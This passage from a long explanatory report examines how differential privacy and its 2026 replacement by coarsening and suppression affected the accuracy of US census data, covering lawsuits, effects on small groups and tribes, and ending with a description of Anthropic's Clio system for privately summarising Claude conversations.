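The 70 percent figure must hold for every method with that budget, including one designed to expose a single resident. Kifer and colleagues got the 49 percent by simulating the noise that the Bureau used. The last two rows apply their formula to the published budget shares. An attacker who wants only someone's race can't learn anything from measurements that ignore race, and the measurements that include race received about two-fifths of the budget. If the attacker knows the block group and wants the block, only the block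 measurements help. With the April 2021 settings, this attacker's chance of success would have been about 10 percent, although the total budget was less than half as large.

The actual protection is far stronger than the headline number suggests, though it is weaker against an attacker who still has several facts to learn. A 49 percent success rate is also high for an attacker who would be right 1 percent of the time by guessing. However, that attacker is unrealistic because she has the exact record of every other resident. Most of the researchers worked for the Bureau, but others can repeat the calculation from the published settings.

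The Bureau's own reconstruction attack also did far worse against this noise than against the 2010 tables. That result covers only one attack, whereas the figures from Kifer and colleagues bound the success of any attack on the noisy measurements.

### Adding blocks together

The Bureau advises users to combine blocks into larger areas before relying on the numbers. In the 2010 test, the average error in total population was 4.8 people for a block, 1.9 for a tract and 1.8 for a county. A tract contained about 87 populated or potentially populated blocks. If the block errors had been independent, the tract total would typically have been off by about 45 people. The errors nearly cancel because the algorithm sets the tract total first and then makes the block totals add up to it.

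The cancellation works best for areas that the algorithm measured directly. The official block groups differ from the ones the algorithm used, and their average error was 16 people. An analyst also can't expect tract-level accuracy for a neighbourhood that cuts through several block groups. The average error for incorporated places, such as towns, was only 3.6 people because the Bureau had redrawn the algorithm's block groups around them. Voting districts are harder because nobody knows their boundaries until the data are out, but most contain many whole tracts. Abowd and colleagues report that the data met the five-point target in all 73 example voting plans that the Department of Justice had supplied, some of them for very small areas.

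Adding up block counts doesn't remove the bias when the blocks are selected by size. Blocks with fewer than ten residents tend to have counts that are too high, so a statewide total for those blocks would also be too high, no matter how many there were.

### What outsiders can do with the published method

In September 2021 the Bureau released the program's full code and every setting, and kept only the random numbers secret. It could never do this with swapping, because an attacker who knew the rules could have started to undo the swaps. Even the size of the errors that swapping caused in most of the 2010 tables is still confidential.

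Anyone can now calculate a margin of error. A tract's total population received ρ = 0.164, so the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the measurement is within about five people of the true count 95 percent of the time. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) argues that researchers can also build the known noise into their statistical models, so that their conclusions allow for it. Ford and Danahy expect the same information to help expert witnesses in voting rights cases give courts a range instead of a single number.

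Outsiders can also check the Bureau's accounting. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) examines a later and more detailed 2020 census product, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File. It finds that the Bureau's formula overstates the privacy loss, so the Bureau added more noise than its chosen budget required.

The published settings describe the noise exactly but not the error from the later processing, which depends on the confidential counts. No formula gives that error, and each run of the program takes a lot of computing. The Bureau therefore ran the final program on the 2010 records and published the results beside the original tables. Users can compare the two, but the original tables contain unknown errors from swapping.

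## Who lost accuracy in the 2020 census

Outsiders can't compare the 2020 tables with the confidential records, so most compared the Bureau's test files with the tables it had published in 2010. Their findings depend heavily on which test file they used. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) explains that the Bureau had tuned the earlier files for privacy, not accuracy. The Bureau raised the privacy-loss budget in April 2021 and again that June.

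The comparison is exact for total population, because swapping left every block's total unchanged, but it is less clear for race, because swapping altered the 2010 race figures.

### Racially mixed precincts

States usually build electoral districts out of precincts, the local areas in which people vote. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, tested the main April 2021 file, with an epsilon of 12.2, and a companion file with an epsilon of 4.5. The average precinct was off by 18 people in the main file and 33 in the companion file. The team then modelled each precinct's error from its racial mix, party vote, turnout and density. Racially mixed precincts lost the most residents relative to precincts where one group predominated. Moderately Democratic precincts also tended to lose people, and high-turnout precincts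 tended to gain them, by roughly 5 to 15 people each.

The team suspected that the pattern came from the Bureau's accuracy target, which protected the share of the largest racial group in an area, but couldn't confirm this. The model explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation, so most of the error in any one precinct didn't follow the pattern.

Congressional districts must have almost equal populations. The team used a computer to draw 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's districts from the noisier counts, those with a privacy-loss budget of 12.2, keeping every district within 0.1 percent of the ideal size. When measured with the published 2010 counts, 9,915 of those maps had at least one district outside that limit.

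In a smaller case, the noisy data produced a one-sided error in East Ramapo, New York, where a federal court had found that school board elections violated the Voting Rights Act. Kenny and colleagues simulated 10,000 maps for the board and counted the districts where most registered voters were Black or Hispanic. New York's voter list doesn't record race, so they predicted it from names and block data. Of the 6,774 maps with two such districts under the 2010 tables, 56 percent had only one under the noisy data, and no map gained any. Across North Carolina, where voters state their race, predictions were wrong 9.9 percent of the time with the noisy data and 10.0 percent with the 2010 tables, so the statewide averages didn't reveal the error that could occur in a single school district.

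The Bureau released a test file with the final settings in August 2021, and the team repeated its analysis. The largest error in any congressional district it studied fell from 2,164 people to 319, and the bias against mixed precincts shrank by about half. The team thought a larger privacy-loss budget would not remove the remaining bias, because the algorithm is designed for accuracy in tracts and towns, which precinct boundaries cut across.

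### Death rates by race and county

To calculate a death rate, researchers divide the number of deaths by the number of residents. Noise in the census changes only the number of residents. Five deaths among 500 residents is a rate of 10 per 1,000, but if the noise lowers the population count to 400, the rate becomes 12.5.

*How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities* (Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery, 2020) compares 2010 death rates calculated with the old method and with differential privacy, for the whole population and for three racial and ethnic groups. It uses the first test file, from October 2019. Rates changed more for Black and Hispanic residents than for white ones, and more in rural counties, where some changed by more than 10 percent. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, a review of privacy rules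 for health data, gives two county examples. With the old method, the death rate for Black residents of McCulloch County, Texas, was 24 percent lower than with differential privacy, and the rate for Hispanic residents of Clarke County, Virginia, was 21 percent higher. The rates for white residents changed by less than half a percent in both counties.

Early files could also be wrong about whole counties. Route Fifty's *Researchers raise concerns with differential privacy use on census data* (2020) reported that Kalawao County, Hawaii, was listed with 716 residents instead of 90. This problem disappeared under the final settings. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* reports that the two counties with fewer than 250 residents were then off by two people on average.

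Li, Coull and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping*, examined the same question using the files of October 2019, May 2020 and August 2022. They studied deaths before the age of 65 in the census tracts of Massachusetts, where 6.6 percent of residents are Black and most Black residents live around Boston, and Georgia, where 30.5 percent are Black. In Massachusetts, the first two files made the Black population's expected deaths too low in most tracts, which makes its death rate look too high. The errors in the 2022 file centred on zero but still varied much more for Black residents than for white ones. The study found no such gap in Georgia.

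The choice of population file barely changed the estimates of inequality. After adjusting for poverty, the premature death rate in Massachusetts was 16 or 17 percent higher for Black residents than for white residents, whichever file was used. In Georgia it was 8 percent higher with every file. A statewide model pools hundreds of tracts, so a researcher estimating the overall gap loses very little accuracy. But a health department that wants the rate for Black residents of one Boston tract still has a poor figure.

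### Rural counties and tribal areas

Under the final settings, a county's total population and its count of white residents are close to those in the 2010 tables. Counts of Black, Hispanic and American Indian residents differ more, and the differences are larger in rural counties than in urban ones. The NRHA (2022), an association for rural health, reports that the noise made infant death rates vary more outside metropolitan areas. A rural county may have only a few dozen Black residents, so an error of five is a large share of them. However, swapping had also altered the 2010 counts, so a gap between the two versions doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

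American Indian tribes use census figures to govern, often figures for a single reservation or tract. Liebler (2022), a University of Minnesota researcher, found that the noise in the Census Bureau's example data left some tribal totals nearly right, made others huge, and wiped out others. Tribes had no official way to tell which figures were wrong. During the comment period on the April 2021 file, the National Congress of American Indians (NCAI) Policy Research Center (2021) compared 617 tribal areas with and without the noise. The Bureau acknowledged that accuracy for tribal areas had declined in that file, and before approving the final settings, it changed which areas the algorithm measures directly.

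Tribes also lost detail in the real 2020 tables because of population thresholds, not noise. *New 2020 Census Rules Make It Harder to Navigate Native American Data* (Gregg, Trostle and Liebler, 2023) describes how these thresholds decide how much detail each tribe gets. According to News4Jax's *Tribal nations face less accurate, more limited 2020 census data* (2023), 80 percent of tribes would get only a population total for their area, with no breakdown by age and sex. In New Mexico, only the Navajo Nation would get the full set of almost two dozen age groups. Sixteen of the state's 22 populated tribal areas would probably get four age groups for each sex, and two pueblos would get none. The thresholds work by coarsening and suppressing data, the methods that the 2026 order leaves to the Bureau.

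### The error that swapping had hidden

The Bureau first answered its critics by pointing to its accuracy target for voting rights cases. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* (2021) reports that the April 2021 version met the target even in towns of 350 to 399 people, smaller than the target required. After complaints about that version, the Bureau changed the processing to reduce the bias against diverse areas.

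It also argued that critics were comparing the new noise with tables that already contained noise, in amounts the Bureau has never disclosed.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) gets around the secrecy by using the raw noisy measurements from the 2010 test, which the Bureau released in April 2023 without any processing. The noise in these measurements averages zero, so the average gap between swapped counts and raw measurements over thousands of areas estimates the average bias from swapping. The same calculation works for the new algorithm. With the final settings, errors were roughly the same size under both methods for most racial and ethnic groups. In the largest towns and cities, swapping tended to count too many white residents and too few Hispanic, Black and Asian residents, and the new algorithm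 had less bias. These estimates are rough because the raw measurements are so noisy.

*Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) rebuilt a swapping program from Bureau publications, court documents and conversations with employees. The program's errors were also similar in size to those from differential privacy, though the two methods could bias a figure in different directions.

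People who need counts by race lost little accuracy on average in the switch from swapping to differential privacy. People who need only the total population of a small area did lose some, because swapping had left those totals unchanged.

### The residents the census missed

The confidential records also contain errors. After each census, the Bureau interviews a separate sample of households and checks whether the census counted them. This Post-Enumeration Survey estimates the net undercount, which is the number of people missed minus the number counted twice or by mistake. The 2020 results from The Washington Times (2022) appear below beside the 2010 figures from The Columbian's *Tiny fraction of U.S. missed in census, higher for minorities*.

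| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | more than 2% missed | 3.3% missed |
| Hispanic residents | 1.5% missed | 4.99% missed |
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | 4.9% missed | 5.64% missed |
| Non-Hispanic white residents | 0.8% too many | 1.64% too many |
| Asian residents | 0.08% missed | 2.62% too many |

The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concluded that the national total was close to correct in both 2010 and 2020, but that the gap in coverage between groups had widened. Young children and renters were also more likely to be missed.

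A tribal tract is meant to have about 4,000 residents. If the census missed people there at the average rate for reservations, its count would be about 225 people too low. The noise added for privacy typically changes the count of an ordinary town of that size by four people.

### Noise against the other errors

The U.S. Census Bureau added no noise to state totals, but the count itself was significantly wrong in 14 states, according to the bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists an undercount of about 5 percent in Arkansas and an overcount of nearly 7 percent in Hawaii.

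For smaller areas, the Bureau relied on simulations in Schafer and Bell (2021), *Block-Level Simulation of Non-Sampling Variability in Decennial Census Population Counts*. Schafer estimated how much a count would vary if the Bureau repeated the same census, with households and census takers making their ordinary mistakes. Bell estimated the error from missing people and counting others wrongly. The table gives the average size of each error, in people, based on the 2010 census.

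| Area | Noise, final settings | Repeating the census | People missed or wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| County of over a million | about 2 | 1,463 | 14,848 |
| Average county | 1.8 | 117 | 964 |
| County of under 1,000 | 1 to 2 | 10 | 23 |
| Average block | 4.9 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Even in the smallest counties, the noise is negligible compared with the other errors. The simulations' assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change that. On the average block, the noise is about as large as the error from people the census missed, and Kenny and colleagues calculate that it raises the variance of block totals by about 75 percent.

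On the smallest blocks, the noise is larger than the census's own counting error. Kenny and colleagues cite a census error of 0.4 people for blocks with one to nine residents, while the noise in the count of a single racial group is typically about three people and varies little with block size. At the 2020 undercount rate for Black residents, about 3.3%, the census would miss three people in a Black population of about 90, and three-quarters of inhabited blocks have 54 or fewer residents in total. The error in block counts for small groups therefore comes mostly from the noise. In a tract with 1,000 Black residents, the undercount of about 33 people matters much more than the noise.

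### Error that cancels and error that repeats

Both the size and the direction of precinct errors matter, because errors in the same direction add up across a district. If 100 precincts each have a random error of about ten people, the errors partly cancel and a district made of all 100 is typically off by about 100. If each precinct also loses two people because of its racial mix, the district loses 200, and the loss grows with each similar precinct added.

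Kenny and colleagues could separate systematic from random error because the Bureau had released two independent runs of the final settings on the 2010 records. If the error were purely random, a place's error in the first run would not predict its error in the second. The correlation between runs was about zero for tracts, but it was 0.45 for blocks, 0.60 for precincts, 0.57 for towns and cities, and 0.63 for the voting-age population of towns and cities. The team squared the last figure and concluded that about 40 percent of the variance is systematic. That is probably too low, because if each error is the sum of a fixed part and a fresh random part, the correlation is itself the fixed part's share of the variance, which would be 63 percent.

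The fixed part of the error comes from the processing, which raises very small counts and lowers large ones. Precincts and block groups that are 30 to 70 percent non-white lose one to three people on average, and small blocks gain two or three. These errors are small in absolute terms, but a second run of the program would hurt largely the same places.

Random error also harms anyone who depends on a single figure. A researcher who studies every tract in Georgia can rely on the errors cancelling, but a tribe that governs one reservation has one number and nothing to average it with. *An Approximate Monte Carlo Simulation Method for Estimating Uncertainty* (Ashmead, Hawes and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by current or former Bureau staff, offers such users a margin of error. The method treats the published file as if it were the confidential one, runs the algorithm on it many times, and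 measures how far each figure moves. This uses up no privacy protection, because the program never touches the real records again. In a test with 100 runs on 2010 data, the estimated errors closely matched the true ones. A single run costs about $1,500. The margin helps the tribe judge how far to trust its number but doesn't make the number more accurate.

The undercount is more systematic. The Congressional Research Service lists groups that the census persistently undercounted from 1990 to 2020, including Black and Hispanic residents, American Indians on reservations, renters and young children. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Census Accuracy Five Key Results and Trends Explained* (2024) puts the survey's national shortfall in 2020 at only 0.24 percent, or 780,000 people, because overcounts of white and Asian residents offset most of the undercounts of Black, Hispanic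 and American Indian residents. The 4.99 percent undercount of Hispanic residents is also a national figure, so it is what remains after local errors cancel.

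## From Alabama's lawsuit to the 2026 ban on noise

Measuring the errors in census tables doesn't settle how much error the public should accept in exchange for confidentiality. For the 2020 redistricting data, the Census Bureau's career executives made that decision when they set the privacy-loss budget. Alabama asked a court to overrule them in 2021, and the Secretary of Commerce took the decision away from them in 2026.

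### Alabama's case

Alabama sued the Department of Commerce and the Bureau on 10 March 2021, together with Robert Aderholt, one of its congressmen, and two voters. In the State of Alabama's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2021), they asked the court to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. They also wanted the redistricting data sooner, because the pandemic had delayed it past the legal deadline of 31 March.

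The Census Act entitles each state to "tabulations of population" for drawing its districts. The plaintiffs argued that deliberately altered figures did not meet this requirement. Aderholt and the voters added that skewed figures would dilute their votes, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. All four also accused the Bureau of adopting the method arbitrarily, in violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. They argued that the size of epsilon was "immaterial" because any amount of noise would be unlawful.

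The government answered that the same Census Act forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a respondent, and that suppression and swapping could no longer prevent identification while keeping the tables useful. It also argued that the final tables would be reliable enough for redistricting, that the plaintiffs were guessing about harm from data nobody had yet seen, and that they had waited too long to sue.

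In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021), issued on 29 June, a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama refused to stop the Bureau, almost entirely because of who was suing and when. The plaintiffs relied on a 1997 law that lets "any person aggrieved" by an unlawful statistical method in the census sue. It lists residents, members of Congress and the two houses of Congress, but not states, so Alabama could not sue under it. Aderholt and the voters could, but they couldn't show any harm before the final data existed. The judges noted that the plaintiffs' own expert had found small rural places gaining people in the test files, so the noise might protect some votes instead of diluting them. Alabama had called the suggestion that it run its own count "silly", but the judges doubted that it could blame the Bureau for its difficulties, since the state's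 constitution lets the legislature run one when the federal count is not "full and satisfactory".

The judges accepted that a failure to follow proper procedure was a real injury, and they let the claim about arbitrary decision-making proceed. But they considered the plaintiffs to have waited far too long to seek an emergency order. The Bureau had announced differential privacy in September 2017, 42 months earlier, and had written it into its plan in December 2018, 27 months earlier.

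Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, told NPR that the state would study the data released in August before deciding what to do next (WFDD, 2021). The plaintiffs dropped the case on 9 September 2021, and the court never decided whether the Census Act allows noise.

### What the Bureau asked the states

The surviving claim included the complaint that states had no real say. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the plaintiffs alleged that the Bureau had not adequately considered how noise and late data would affect the states' redistricting. Utah and other states filed a brief in support, as did the historian Margo Anderson.

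The record partly supports them. Alabama received the test files the Bureau issued from October 2019 to April 2021, and complaints about those files led the Bureau to raise the budget and change the processing. But the Bureau had committed to differential privacy ten months before it issued the first file. States could influence how much noise the Bureau added and where, but they had no comparable chance to argue about whether to use it.

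### An uncertainty that users could ignore

danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy, who studied the dispute through fieldwork, explained its bitterness differently in *Differential Perspectives* (2022). Census users had long treated the tables as exact counts. They had practical reasons to, since states draw congressional districts to almost equal populations and a margin of error would make nonsense of that precision. Miscounts, filled-in answers and swapping meant that the figures had never been exact. But the Bureau printed them as whole numbers without margins of error, and users could ignore all this.

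Differential privacy ended that, because the Bureau announced that it was adding error and published test files in which anyone could look up their own town and see it. boyd and Sarathy call the shared belief in exact figures a "statistical imaginary". They argue that when users lost that belief, they also lost confidence in the Bureau, and that technical repairs and better communication would not be enough to restore trust. The Bureau and its users would also need a new shared understanding of what census figures are.

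Alabama's position on epsilon fits this account, since a state worried only about accuracy would have cared how much noise there was. The long acceptance of swapping fits it too, since swapping's errors in counts by race were later found to be about as large as those of the new method. The Bureau published the code and settings of the new system, which it had never done for swapping, and met far more distrust. However, the early complaints also had a factual basis. The first test file contained some very large errors, and block totals in the final tables were less accurate than in 2010. boyd and Sarathy's argument best explains why the dispute continued after the corrections of June 2021, although party politics could also have prolonged it.

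### The Florida suit

America First Legal, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, President Trump's deputy chief of staff, brought a second challenge in September 2025. It sued on behalf of two Florida political groups, some of their officers and Congressman Byron Donalds to force the Bureau to release new 2020 results. The suit attacked both differential privacy and imputation, the Bureau's practice of using statistics to fill in missing people. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, points out that the state population totals contained no noise.

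According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), the court dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the four-year time limit had passed. Columbia Gorge News reports that the plaintiffs refiled but dropped their challenge to differential privacy, keeping only the one to imputation. Democracy Docket's *Court blocks right-wing effort to rig Census count* reports that in July a three-judge panel also dismissed that challenge, with one dissent, finding that the plaintiffs lacked standing and had sued too late. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the administration, which had already banned noise by other means, asked the justices to uphold the dismissal.

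### Department Administrative Order 216-26

The order took effect on 4 June 2026, the day the Department of Commerce issued it. It covers everything published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the national economic accounts. It forbids noise in every product and makes coarsening the preferred method. It allows suppression only as a last resort, where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

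The Department justified the ban in a few lines. It said that its "primary objective" is to provide accurate and objective information and that any use of noise is "inconsistent" with its policies. The order doesn't mention differential privacy or the 2020 census, and it cites no measurement of error. It does note that different products fall under different confidentiality laws, which don't all demand the same level of protection, and it requires a legal evaluation of each product before release. Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion", even where the law did not require it, had undermined confidence in the Department's products. NPR asked her for examples and received none.

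Nobody outside government had a chance to comment, and data users learned of the change after it took effect. Alabama, by contrast, had received test files before the 2020 method took effect. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, to its author's knowledge, because it overrides the technical expertise of the statistical agencies. The Census Bureau, however, writes that the Department developed the policy with the Bureau's technical guidance. A state government was again worried, this time about losing data. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management warns in a 2026 guide that the policy may make community-level figures less timely, useful and detailed.

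The Bureau explained how it interpreted the order in internal guidance dated 31 July, and its leaders presented that interpretation on 2 August at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Boston, the statistics profession's annual conference. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) gives the fullest account. Nick Hart attended the session and heads the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public data policy.

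| Method | Status for published products |
|---|---|
| Coarsening, such as wider age bands or larger areas | Preferred |
| Random rounding | Allowed if a Bureau committee approves it for that product, but not for the 2030 census |
| Suppression | Last resort |
| Added noise, including differential privacy | Barred |
| Swapping | Barred |
| Synthetic data as the final protection | Barred |
| Synthetic data for filling in missing answers, modelling small areas or testing code | Allowed |

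Michael Lachanski, a deputy director, justified the ban on swapping by saying that both the academic literature and the Bureau had long classed it as noise. The order prevents the Bureau from returning to the methods behind its 2010 tables, which critics of the 2020 census had used as their standard of accuracy.

The order doesn't apply to published data, including the 2020 census, or to the annual population estimates that build on it. Bureau staff can still use noise in conference papers and journal articles that carry a disclaimer. A set of job statistics based on state unemployment insurance records will keep its noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in their data-sharing agreements.

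### The delayed American Community Survey

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households every year about dozens of topics, including income, schooling, housing and language. For most of these topics, it is the only source of local figures. The Bureau had planned to publish the one-year results for 2025 in the autumn. On 4 August it announced that it had no release date while it assessed the order's impact, according to Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data*. A month later, more than a hundred organisations, including the National Association of Counties and the American Academy of Pediatrics, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce through The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users. They called the delay a direct result of the order.

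On 29 October the Bureau published the one-year figures, the survey's first release under the new policy (CTData, *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). The full tables cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, and a shorter set covers places with 20,000 or more, so these figures are the part of the survey where confidentiality is easiest to protect. The five-year figures also cover neighbourhoods and the smallest counties. As of mid-October, neither the five-year figures nor the one-year file of anonymised individual records had a release date, according to the Census State Data Centers (2026). On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working to publish the five-year figures in January 2027. It does not expect a five-year release to comply fully with the order until 2029.

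### Will data disappear?

Accounts of the Boston session differ. Hart reports that the Bureau's leaders said explicitly that they would not discontinue any statistical product, though some would change over a year or two. He considered this the most important news of the day. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials confirmed they would pull entire data sets from publication. Its reporter worked from live notes taken by audience members.

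Both accounts could describe the same plans. The Bureau could keep a product such as the American Community Survey but drop many of its tables, and someone who relies on one of those tables would say that a data set had gone. Hart himself quotes Michael Hawes, who chaired the session, as saying that there would be consequences and that this was "unavoidable". But a listener's hopes or fears can also shape summaries like "no product discontinued" and "entire data sets pulled", and the Bureau has not published a full list of affected products that would settle the question.

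The accounts agree on small populations. According to the notes, an unnamed official said that small groups had always been the hardest to protect and were also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance", and that the Bureau had important work to do to meet those communities' concerns. Hart reports that the panel acknowledged the likely loss of detail for small areas and small populations, a problem the Bureau has struggled with for decades.

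One Bureau employee, speaking anonymously to NPR in June, called the order "cataclysmic" and expected it to end much of the Bureau's data production.

### Who sets the balance

The defenders' best argument is about who has the authority to decide. Hawes told the Boston audience that balancing accuracy and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision". Hart, speaking from the floor, said staff had long presented policy choices such as epsilon as technical. No mathematical result required the Bureau's executives to choose an epsilon of 19.61. The Census Act gives the Secretary broad discretion over the form and content of the census, and the Secretary answers to an elected president. The acting director, George Cook, described the order's purpose as a blunt statement that the Bureau will "disseminate more or less what it's collected", which people can understand without training in statistics.

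Critics accept that accuracy can legitimately come first. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users objects that the order restricts methods without guaranteeing accuracy. If the Secretary wanted more accurate tables at greater risk to confidentiality, he could have ordered a larger privacy-loss budget, but he removed the tools instead. Hart's own distinction supports the critics. He leaves policy officials to decide how much risk to accept and the agency's statisticians to decide how to carry out that choice. By that test, a ranking of methods that applies to every product looks like a technical decision. The Data Foundation takes no position on whether the order should stand.

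The Bureau has not relaxed its standard of confidentiality either. Its leaders said in Boston that reconstruction and re-identification of individual responses remain unacceptable. They also said that accuracy, confidentiality and the availability of detailed data trade off against one another. Because the Bureau holds confidentiality fixed and puts accuracy first, it has to limit the detailed data it publishes.

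Talking Points Memo also reports that groups associated with Miller and with Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had campaigned against these privacy methods, and that experts and advocacy groups suspected a political motive for the change. The officials in Boston denied a political motive. The Association of Public Data Users says recent reporting describes officials citing the order as a reason to stop collecting some demographic information in the 2030 census.

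### Rounded, merged and missing figures

Small counts illustrate the critics' claim that coarsening may not improve accuracy. If the Bureau rounds every count to the nearest five and final digits are evenly spread, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.4, the same as for simple noise at an epsilon of 1. Rounding has the advantage that no error exceeds two, but its errors can all go in the same direction. If a hundred blocks have 12 residents each, every block is rounded to 10, and the total is 1,000 instead of 1,200. With independent noise at an epsilon of 1, the total would typically be off by about 14.

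Random rounding, which the Bureau still allows for some products, avoids this bias. It would round a count of 12 to 10 three times in five and to 15 twice in five, so the average would still be 12. The typical error on each count is about 2.4, which is larger than with the noise. The order therefore permits some deliberate random error, as long as it comes from rounding.

Rounding also protects people unevenly. In the story of the two professors, the number of wealthy students fell from 202 to 201 when John dropped out. Rounded to the nearest five, both figures become 200, which hides the change. Had the number fallen from 203 to 202, the published figures would have been 205 and 200, and the student who knew that only John had left would have learned about his parents' income. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak for every possible count, but rounding does not. Hart notes that the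 Bureau has yet to explain how it will measure the risk under the new rules.

Rounding probably won't be enough for the smallest places, where the Bureau would have to merge figures or withhold them. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents, and the Association of Public Data Users expects that even some county data may be hard to publish. A merged figure can be accurate for the larger area but gives no information about the individual places within it. Researchers could apply to see the full data in secure facilities, but the association doubts that rural communities have the staff or money to do so.

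The defenders reply, as Hart reports, that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them, whereas a noisy figure looks like any other. A blank would have misled tribal governments less than a false zero, because they had no official way to spot the wrong figures in the Bureau's early example data.

But a visible gap is useful mainly as a warning. Someone with noisy figures for a hundred blocks can add them up and calculate a margin of error from the published settings, which is impossible with a hundred blanks. A return to the 1980 suppression rules could have removed most of the block tables that states use for redistricting. Under the ban, small places and small groups, which already had the largest relative errors, would get merged figures or none instead of uncertain ones.

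Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR that the 2030 redistricting data will need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would probably find the coarsened version unusable. He has a stake in the dispute, but Alabama's lawyers also argued in 2021 that the state could not draw fair districts without good local figures. The Bureau plans to publish a test file in mid-2027 and make decisions in 2028 after public feedback. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, though by then the Bureau will have spent years designing a system without noise.

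## Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising Claude conversations

The 2026 order leaves the Census Bureau with coarsening and suppression. Anthropic relies on the same two methods in Clio, but for a different reason. Most of Clio's output is text, and Tamkin and colleagues found differential privacy difficult to apply to text.

Clio groups real conversations so that staff can see what people do with Claude, including uses that nobody predicted. Testing before a model's release can check only for problems the testers think of. In a million conversations from October 2024, the largest category was building web and mobile apps, at just over 10 percent. The thousands of smaller clusters included dream interpretation, crossword hints and preparing for disasters. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

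### One conversation, stage by stage

A hypothetical school bus driver in a town of 900 people tells Claude that she has just learned she has multiple sclerosis, names the bus company she works for, and asks for help with a letter requesting shorter routes.

Clio draws a random sample of conversations, and the driver's happens to be in it. A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the conversation and answers a few set questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. Anthropic instructs the model to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places, contact details and every other proper noun. It also tells the model not to avoid harmful or sensitive subjects, because vague answers would be useless for spotting misuse. For the driver, the answer might be, "The user asked for help writing to an employer to request shorter driving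 routes because of multiple sclerosis." The town and the company are left out, but the illness could easily remain because it isn't a proper noun.

Clio then groups the answers by meaning. Another program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means sorts the lists into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k centre points, assigns every answer to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The driver's answer probably lands among requests for lighter duties after surgery or fewer hours during cancer treatment. K-means puts every answer in a group, so an unusual request joins the nearest one even if it fits badly. Anthropic keeps the values of k secret because they would help people running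 a coordinated operation work out how small it must be to avoid forming a group of its own.

Next, Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It checks both because one person with two hundred chats on the same subject could otherwise fill a group alone. Tamkin and colleagues don't give the minimums. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Clio now also merges some groups too small to publish separately, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially. If the driver's group fell short, her conversation would disappear from the results or end up in a broader group with a vaguer description, much like a small Kansas county under the new census rules.

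If the group is large enough, a more capable model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reads 50 randomly chosen answers from the group and the 50 closest answers outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, again leaving out private information. The outside answers help it choose a title that distinguishes the group from its neighbours. The title might be "Write letters requesting workplace adjustments for health reasons". Multiple sclerosis will probably not appear unless many members of the group mentioned it.

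The same model, with different instructions, then rates the title and description for privacy. Clio removes anything that scores below 3. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

| Score | What the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A case study of a named 14-year-old boy |
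| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A job application to a seafood restaurant in a named small town |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An invitation to visit family in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Somebody, but only with a lot of context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | An explanation of lists and sets in the programming language Python |

The score depends on how many people the text could describe, not on how sensitive it is. In the examples Anthropic gives the model, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because it contains no identifying details. Questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris also score 5. The driver's cluster would score 5 too, although it concerns people's health.

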